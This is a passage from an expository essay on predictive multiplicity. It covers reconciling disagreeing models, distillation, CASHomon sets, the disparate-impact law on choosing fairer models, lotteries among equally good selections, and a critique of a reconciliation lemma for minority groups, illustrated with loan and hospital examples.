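Pulling predictions toward the consensus can preserve a property of the class with some loss of accuracy. For applicants with one missed payment, the consensus of the two models is 0.425 and the observed default rate is 0.20. Pairwise reconciliation lowers the first model's prediction from 0.50 to 0.3125, halfway between the consensus and the observed rate. Predicted risk still rises with missed payments, and the models now differ by less than 0.04. But the first model's prediction for this group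 is still 0.11 too high, an error that Reconcile would have removed.

Haghighat and colleagues tested the methods by predicting income in the Adult data, rearrest in COMPAS, and recent changes of address and long commutes in the American Community Survey. For each task they kept the 25 models with the lowest validation Brier scores from five families, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. Their pool therefore mixes several classes and has a fixed size instead of a fixed tolerance. They repeated each experiment with ten random splits of the data. The table gives percentage changes on test cases, relative to the plain average of the 25 models. Two predictions conflict if they differ by more than 0.05.

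| Change relative to the plain average | Adult | COMPAS | Change of address | Long commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting predictions, pairwise reconciliation | −99.7% | −99.8% | −90.5% | −96.1% |
| Gap between highest and lowest prediction, pairwise reconciliation | −84.6% | −89.6% | −69.7% | −76.9% |
| Accuracy, pairwise reconciliation | +0.28% | −0.73% | +0.99% | +2.58% |
| Accuracy, pairwise reconciliation with local patching | −0.35% | −2.27% | −0.08% | −2.34% |
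| Accuracy, best single model | +0.37% | +0.43% | −0.06% | +2.61% |

Pairwise reconciliation removed most of the disagreement with little change in accuracy, but the single model with the best validation accuracy was slightly more accurate on three of the four tasks. These results give an analyst who cares only about accuracy little reason to use reconciliation. Adding outlier correction did not improve agreement. With both techniques, conflicting predictions fell by only 57 to 67 percent.

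Haghighat and colleagues prefer combinations that include local patching, partly because of neighbourhood agreement, the average absolute difference between a prediction and the outcomes of the 30 most similar validation cases. Unlike squared error, this measure rewards exaggerated predictions. If 30 percent of the neighbours default, predicting 0.3 gives an average difference of 0.42, while predicting 0 gives 0.30. Majority voting, which pushes predictions toward 0 and 1, scored best on this measure in all four tasks. The measure is therefore weak evidence for local patching. Adding local patching to pairwise reconciliation alone also lowered accuracy in every task.

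### Distilling the consensus

As a last step, Haghighat and colleagues propose distillation, training one simple model to reproduce the predictions of a more complicated one. The lender would then have a readable rule and could discard the 25 models and their patches. The paper's results tables don't include a distilled model, so what is lost in distillation has to be inferred.

A distilled model belongs to the interpretable class, so its true loss cannot be lower than that of the best model in the class. In the loan example, Reconcile produced the predictions 0.35, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.65. The split on a that best reproduces them predicts 0.425 for applicants who answer no and 0.575 for those who answer yes. Its Brier score is 0.2331, worse than the reconciled model's 0.21625 and the original split's 0.2275, so distillation lost more accuracy than leaving the class had gained.

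The lender also has to choose between models again. The split on b reproduces the consensus equally well but gives an applicant from group 10 a risk of 0.425 instead of 0.575, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the lender's decision depends on the split. If the lender then adjusts each split's predictions to match observed default rates, it gets back the two models it started with.

The midpoint identity holds for any target, including a consensus, so it limits how much distilled models can disagree. If two distilled models each have a mean squared distance of e from the consensus, their mean squared disagreement is at most 4e. In the example, e is 0.005625, so the limit is 0.0225, and the actual disagreement is 0.01125.

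An analyst can measure a distilled model's distance from a consensus without knowing any outcomes, so the distance contains none of the outcome noise found in a Brier score. If the distance is small, the choice among distilled models makes little difference for most people. A large distance means that the interpretable class cannot express the consensus, and predictive multiplicity can return because several distilled models may be nearly equally good.

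Another readable class may express the consensus exactly. For example, the reconciled loan model starts at 0.35 and adds 0.15 for each "yes", a rule that fits on an index card. If the lender distils this model into the class of such additive rules, e is zero and there is only one best model.

Distillation can even improve accuracy when the true probabilities satisfy the restriction. In the example with missed payments, the reconciled model predicts 0.30, 0.20 and 0.70. The closest predictions that never fall are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.70, and their Brier score is 0.162, down from 0.167. The true probabilities also never fall, and the class of predictions that never fall is closed under averaging. Under those two conditions, moving to the nearest member of the class cannot take the predictions further from the true probabilities. The class of one-split models meets neither condition. An analyst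 who does not know whether a restriction is true can compare Brier scores before and after distillation on fresh cases.

### Widening the class instead

An analyst can also give up a narrow class openly, by listing more types of model before the search begins. Fiona Ewald, Martin Binder and colleagues do this in *CASHomon Sets*, named after Rashomon sets and CASH (combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation), the task of choosing a learning algorithm and its settings together. They fix a dataset, a list of algorithms and a range of settings for each algorithm. Each permitted combination of algorithm and settings produces one model, and these models make up the hypothesis class. A model enters the CASHomon set if its loss is close enough to that of the best model of any type, within 5 percent in the experiments. An algorithm that produces no such model is not represented in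 the set.

A CASHomon set can span several model classes, but it includes only models that some training run returns. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this limit using linear models with two coefficients. The good models fill an ellipse, but adjusting the penalties on the coefficients reaches only part of it. A CASHomon set might therefore exclude the most extreme competing models that Marx and colleagues found by searching all linear classifiers.

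Finding the set takes a lot of computation. The experiments used 8,000 settings for each algorithm, and measuring the loss of one setting by cross-validation took 100 training runs. Ewald and colleagues therefore developed TruVarImp, which tests some settings and uses a statistical model to estimate a range for the loss of each of the others. The cut-off for membership depends on the best loss, which is also unknown at first, so TruVarImp tracks both the settings that could still be the best and those that could still fall on either side of the cut-off. At each step, it tests the setting expected to most reduce the uncertainty about these two groups. It classifies a setting once the estimated range for its loss lies entirely on one side of every plausible cut-off. Averaged over nine datasets, TruVarImp identified members better than random testing, a standard search for the best model and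 several related methods.

The composition of the sets varied by dataset. On bicycle rentals, only boosted trees qualified. On breast cancer, the set contained 234 penalised logistic regressions and 130 neural networks but no trees. On a version of COMPAS with only yes/no features, every algorithm contributed, including 19 models from an optimiser for sparse trees. On the FICO data, that optimiser contributed none, but the set included 33 penalised logistic regressions and ten ordinary trees as well as 288 boosted-tree models. So a wide class can still leave readable models to choose from. The comparison puts sparse trees at a disadvantage, because their optimiser minimises errors while the experiment uses the Brier score to compare models.

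Widening the class reduced disagreement on only some datasets. On Monk2, where Xin and colleagues found about 10⁸ near-best sparse trees, a neural network reached a Brier score of zero. Because the tolerance was 5 percent of the best score, it also fell to zero, and the set shrank to effectively one model. Some trees in the Rashomon set from TreeFARMS did worse on the test cases than predicting the same probability for everyone. Roth and colleagues' explanation fits this dataset well, since restricting the class to small trees had excluded a far better model. On COMPAS with yes/no features, however, the models in the wider set were more accurate than the sparse trees, but their predictions were also more widely spread.

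The choice of class also affected explanations. In COMPAS, most sparse trees gave one variable about prior offences either almost no importance or almost the highest importance of any variable. Most models in the wider set gave it between a quarter and six tenths of the importance of their top variable. Ewald and colleagues conclude that explanations from a single type of model may be incomplete. With their method, though, an analyst who wants only readable models must currently exclude the other algorithms before the search.

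A class widened to include several model types still excludes some models. The average of a boosted model and a logistic regression is usually outside it, and so is the model produced by reconciling the two. Combining classes can also create disagreement that none of them has alone. In the loan example, the one-split class combines the models that use only a with the models that use only b. Each of these two classes is closed under averaging and has a single best model, so the tie appears only when the analyst allows both.

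Adding a different class can remove the same tie. If the lender also allows additive rules, which include the true model, both one-split models drop out of the Rashomon set at any tolerance below 0.0225.

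## Whether many good models are a freedom or a fault

If the lender keeps the one-split class, it still has to pick one of the two tied models, and the choice can affect men and women differently. Suppose 1,000 applicants are split equally among the four groups. Women make up 75 of the 250 applicants in each of groups 00 and 01, and 175 of the 250 in each of groups 10 and 11. Within each group, men and women have the same default risk. The lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.5.

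| Model | Women refused | Men refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split on a | 70% | 30% | 0.35 |
| Split on b | 50% | 50% | 0.35 |

The split on b closes the gap without reducing accuracy. Some researchers conclude that a large set of good models gives an institution the freedom to choose a fairer one, and perhaps a duty to do so. Others ask how the lender can justify refusing the applicant from group 01, whom the split on a would have accepted.

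### A duty to search

In *Model Multiplicity* (2022), Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas discuss both sides. In Behzad and colleagues' summary of their argument, a developer with many equally accurate models can also select for fairness or robustness without giving up accuracy. To make the choice less arbitrary, the developer should state in advance which criteria a model must meet, such as a minimum accuracy and similar true positive rates across groups.

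American law offers a basis for a duty to search. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in such a case.

1. The plaintiff shows that a company's system gives opportunities to different groups at different rates.
2. The company argues that the disparity is a business necessity, usually because its model is the most accurate available.
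3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the company's purpose.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a 2024 law article by Black and others, argues that predictive multiplicity weakens the defence in the second step, because a model's disparity is not necessary for accuracy if an equally accurate model has a smaller one. The article therefore proposes requiring companies to search for a fairer model before deploying one.

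The federal government has since retreated from the doctrine. In April 2025, an executive order made enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority for all agencies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission later abandoned such cases too, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the doctrine from its rules on equal access to credit.

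That change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog. Two nonprofits and two companies are challenging it in court. They argue in their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026), that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. The last brief is due in January 2027, and lenders must follow the new rule unless the court sets it aside.

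The disparate impact doctrine still applies to many loans. LexBlog's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) notes that it remains available for home mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and that state laws are unchanged, so the new rule matters most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, says that state and federal protections against unjustified disparate impact remain enforceable.

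The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office would require plaintiffs to identify an alternative that is both less problematic and equally effective. A model that ties with the employer's could meet that standard, but one that is a percentage point less accurate might not. The tolerance would then be a legal question as well as a statistical one. The opinion does not change the statute, and Burrows (2026), who formerly chaired the commission that issued the guidelines, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act still protects workers against unfair AI screening.

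### How much a deliberate search gains

A duty to search would achieve little if all good models were about equally unfair. Dai and colleagues therefore compared the fairest near-optimal model with one picked at random. They used an unusually large set, which includes any assignment of yes/no decisions to the people in a dataset if its expected accuracy is within the tolerance of the best achievable.

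Reversing the best decision for a person whose true probability is p raises the expected number of errors by |2p − 1|, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.1 at p = 0.55. With 1,000 applicants and a tolerance of 0.005, the institution can accept five extra expected errors, enough to reverse the decisions for 50 people at p = 0.55.

To equalise two groups' approval rates, the search starts with the people closest to the cut-off. It changes approvals to refusals in the group with the higher rate, and refusals to approvals in the other, until the gap closes or the tolerance runs out. Dai and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest possible gap. They estimated the true probabilities with logistic regression and ran the search on three datasets.

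| | German borrowers | Adult (income) | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 46,443 | 184,308 |
| Tolerance at which the search removes the gap | 0.004 | Just over 0.02 | Under 0.005 |
| Decisions that a random member of the set changes, at a tolerance of 0.02 | 12% | 7% | 5% |

Random picks did much worse than the search. For the German borrowers, the fairest of 40 random models at a tolerance of 0.02 would typically reduce the gap by 46 percent, whereas the search removed it at a fifth of that tolerance. In the health data, random picks from the full set hardly helped. Random picks among logistic regressions did better, and Dai and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

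These results show what a search could achieve at best. The set does not restrict the form of the model, so a search within one hypothesis class may find less. A random member of the set is also a weak comparison. Dai and colleagues prove that in large datasets almost every member performs nearly as badly as the tolerance allows, so a company that trained the most accurate model it could would not end up with a typical member.

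The search also amounts to setting a separate cut-off for each group, so a man and a woman with the same predicted risk can receive different decisions. Legal scholars disagree about whether a company may use protected characteristics in this way. The split on b avoids this problem because it closes the gap without using sex, but a lender cannot count on finding such a model.

Choosing a fairer model also changes whose decisions depend on the choice of model. At the tolerance that removed the gap for the German borrowers, the search changed the decisions for 11.6 percent of women and 3.3 percent of men, compared with 6.2 and 5.1 percent for models drawn at random from the Rashomon set. Dai and colleagues count this unequal exposure to inconsistent decisions as a new disparity. But in the group with fewer approvals, the search only turns refusals into approvals. If that group is women, only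 the 3.3 percent of men who lose an approval have a complaint.

### Voting and drawing lots

An institution can tell someone who would have been accepted under an equally good model that it chose its model for a purpose. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) distinguishes intentional choices, which a developer makes knowing their effect, from conventional ones, such as using a popular default, and arbitrary ones, such as the random starting point of a neural network. A lender that picks the split on b to treat women and men alike has made an intentional choice, so it has a reason to give the man from group 01, though he may reject it.

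If no such reason favours one model, the institution can combine the models or choose one at random. Black, Raghavan and Barocas suggest three methods: a majority vote, a randomly chosen model for each person, and one randomly chosen model for everybody. Behzad and colleagues compared these three methods with sequential Reconcile.

Voting can improve accuracy when the models make different errors. In Marx and colleagues' example, each of the four linear classifiers fails on a different group, so a majority vote classifies everyone correctly. Voting does not help when most of the models share an error, and it gives people whom only a minority of the models favor no chance of a favorable decision.

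Both random methods keep the average accuracy of the models. If the lender draws between the two splits, an applicant from group 10 has a 50 percent chance of a loan under either method. About half the group gets loans if the lender makes a new draw for each person, but a single draw means it accepts or refuses the whole group. Black, Raghavan and Barocas consider random predictions unsuitable for many uses, but see a case for them when decisions are minor and frequent, because over many decisions each person's results reflect the disagreement among the models.

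Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman reject the premise that choosing one good model is arbitrary. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Creel co-wrote, adopts their definition, under which a model is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. No member of a Rashomon set is arbitrary in this sense, but it may be unfair for many institutions to use the same model repeatedly.

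### The same people refused everywhere

If ten lenders all use the split on a, they all refuse an applicant from group 10. If each lender instead picks one of the two splits at random, the chance that all ten refuse this applicant is 1 in 1,024. Creel and Hellman recommend random choice for this reason. Random choice doesn't help applicants from group 11, who are rejected under both models.

Ganesh and colleagues trace such shared refusals to conventional choices. Developers who use the same popular components tend to produce models that behave alike, even if many different good models exist. The evidence is mixed on how common the problem is. Gorecki and Hardt rarely found people whom all 50 of their language models rejected, but Jain and colleagues found many in a hospital setting.

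Jain and colleagues studied decisions with a fixed number of places. They measure the usefulness of a selection by the share of selected people who turn out to be qualified. If n people include n′ qualified ones, the number of ways to fill k places with exactly k′ qualified people is

C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten candidates, six of them qualified, there are 15 × 4 = 60 ways to fill five places with four qualified people. Jain and colleagues call the existence of many equally useful selections allocation multiplicity. They argue that the Rashomon set is valuable only to the extent that it leads to a wide range of such selections.

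Their data came from a hospital programme for high-risk patients and was made partly synthetic to protect privacy. They sampled good models in four ways, by varying the features, the training cases, the order of those cases or the weights of a neural network. Each method produced roughly 1,000 to 1,700 models within 0.01 of its best validation loss. They then used each model to fill 250 places with the highest-scoring of 1,000 patients. In the results below, the qualified patients are the 32 percent who have at least two chronic illnesses in the following year.

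| | Selections by the sampled models | All equally useful selections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two random selections treat a patient alike | 95–99% | 80% |
| Qualified patients whom no selection includes | 15–30% | None |
| Lowest ratio of illnesses, selected Black patients to selected white patients | 1.12–1.19 | 0.86 |

A ratio above 1 means the selected Black patients were sicker than the selected white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. Searching the good models reduced this disparity but never removed it. Averaging the models' predictions did not fix the narrow selections either, because the average model still favoured older patients.

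The comparison in the last column depends on hindsight. A hospital cannot choose among all equally useful selections, because it does not know who will have two illnesses next year. The selection with a ratio of 0.86 uses those future illnesses to take the sickest patients first. Jain and colleagues accept this and treat the gap as a reason to collect better information. When no model selects a patient, the reason may therefore be missing information in the records more than the hospital's choice of model.

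In one of their tests, which doesn't require hindsight, they ranked possible selections by the patients' predicted scores and found that the best and the 10,000th best differed in usefulness by less than 0.01 on average. This supports one of their proposals, a lottery among patients close to the cut-off. It does not support a much wider lottery, because swapping a few patients near the cut-off is enough to generate 10,000 selections, and swapping two of 250 patients can change the usefulness by at most 0.008.

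Jain and colleagues also defend lotteries on moral grounds. In the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, people can have claims to a good, for example because they need it. When people have equal claims and there isn't enough for everyone, each should have an equal chance of getting it. A fixed ranking gives some of them no chance, even if their scores barely differ.

### What reconciliation does to this freedom

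Reconciliation reduces the number of models an institution can defend, because it shows that some of them are wrong about an identifiable group. In the loan example, groups 01 and 10 have the same default rate, so a lender that uses the split on b can no longer justify refusing an applicant in group 01 as a worse risk than one in group 10.

The reconciled model predicts 0.5 for both groups, so the lender accepts them and refuses only group 11, which contains 35 percent of women and 15 percent of men. Both sexes receive more loans than under the split on b, but the gap between them returns, at 20 percentage points. The error rate is still 0.35.

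The lender can still close the gap by refusing group 01 and accepting group 10, which reproduces the decisions of the split on b at the same error rate. The lender now chooses between decision rules instead of models, and has to give its real reason for the difference. Reconciliation can also help with the search that Dai and colleagues recommend, which needs accurate probabilities to identify the people for whom the decision can change with little increase in error.

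Some apparent freedom disappears with more data. If the default rate in group 10 had been 0.7 in the fresh cases, accepting that group would have raised the error rate. The two models would have seemed equally good only because the lender had too little data to tell them apart.

Agreement can also make shared refusals more common. Suppose several lenders refuse anyone with a risk above 0.45. Before reconciliation, an applicant from group 10 could get a loan from any lender that used the split on b. Afterwards, every lender predicts 0.5 and refuses. The new estimate is more accurate, and the earlier loans depended on a mistake, but the applicant can no longer get a loan from any of them because the estimate is five percentage points above the cut-off. Lenders that want to avoid this could agree on the probabilities and still use a lottery for cases near the cut-off.

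Jain and colleagues add that reconciliation starts from the existing models' predictions, so it does not help a qualified patient if all the models give that patient a low score.

### The guarantee for minority groups

Behzad and colleagues defend reconciliation as a way to protect minorities. They argue that if one model is accurate for a minority group and the other is not, the second should learn from the first. Their experiment with random guesses for a racial minority fits this claim, but the lemma they offer in support is much weaker than it sounds.

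The lemma applies to groups whose share of the population is at least √(4ε + 3α), where ε is the gap and α the share that Reconcile permits. It states that, within such a group, the worse model's Brier score after reconciliation is at most the better model's original score plus √(4ε + 3α).

In their experiments, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, so the square root is 0.97. The lemma then covers only groups that make up at least 97 percent of the population, and it allows an increase of 0.97 in a score that cannot exceed 1. With both parameters at 0.01, the minimum share is still about 26 percent, and the permitted increase of 0.26 is larger than the score of a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone.

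Both parameters would have to fall to about 0.0014 to cover a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Reconcile would then need on the order of 170 trillion fresh cases by its formula, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof also contains an error. Reconciliation never raises a model's Brier score over the whole population, but the proof assumes that the same is true within the group. In one counterexample, 40 percent of people belong to a group where the outcome always happens, it never happens to anyone else, and each model makes one prediction for everybody.

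| Model | Prediction for everybody | Brier score, population | Brier score, group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Second model, before | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Both models, after | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The two models disagree about everyone, so Reconcile moves both predictions to the overall average of 0.4. Both models improve across the population, but the first model's score in the group becomes four times as bad. With ε and α set to 0.001, the lemma would limit the second model's final score in the group to about 0.17, but the actual score is 0.36.

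A weaker guarantee does hold when predictions stay between 0 and 1. Within a group that makes up a share g of the population, the two final models' Brier scores can differ by at most 2ε + α/g. For a tenth of the population, with ε and α both at 0.01, this bound is 0.12. The two models are therefore about equally accurate for the group, though both may be inaccurate.

In the experiment with random guesses, much of the disagreement was within the minority group, so the patches could correct errors there. In the counterexample, the disagreement region mixes the minority group with everyone else, and the patch follows the majority's outcomes.

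An institution can prevent this by splitting each disagreement region by group membership and correcting the parts separately. Apart from sampling error and rounding, a patch confined to the group can only lower the group's Brier score. In the example, the first patch within the group would raise the first model's prediction there from 0.7 to 1. But the institution would need enough past cases from the group to measure its outcomes, and it would have to use group membership when making predictions, a practice whose legality is disputed.
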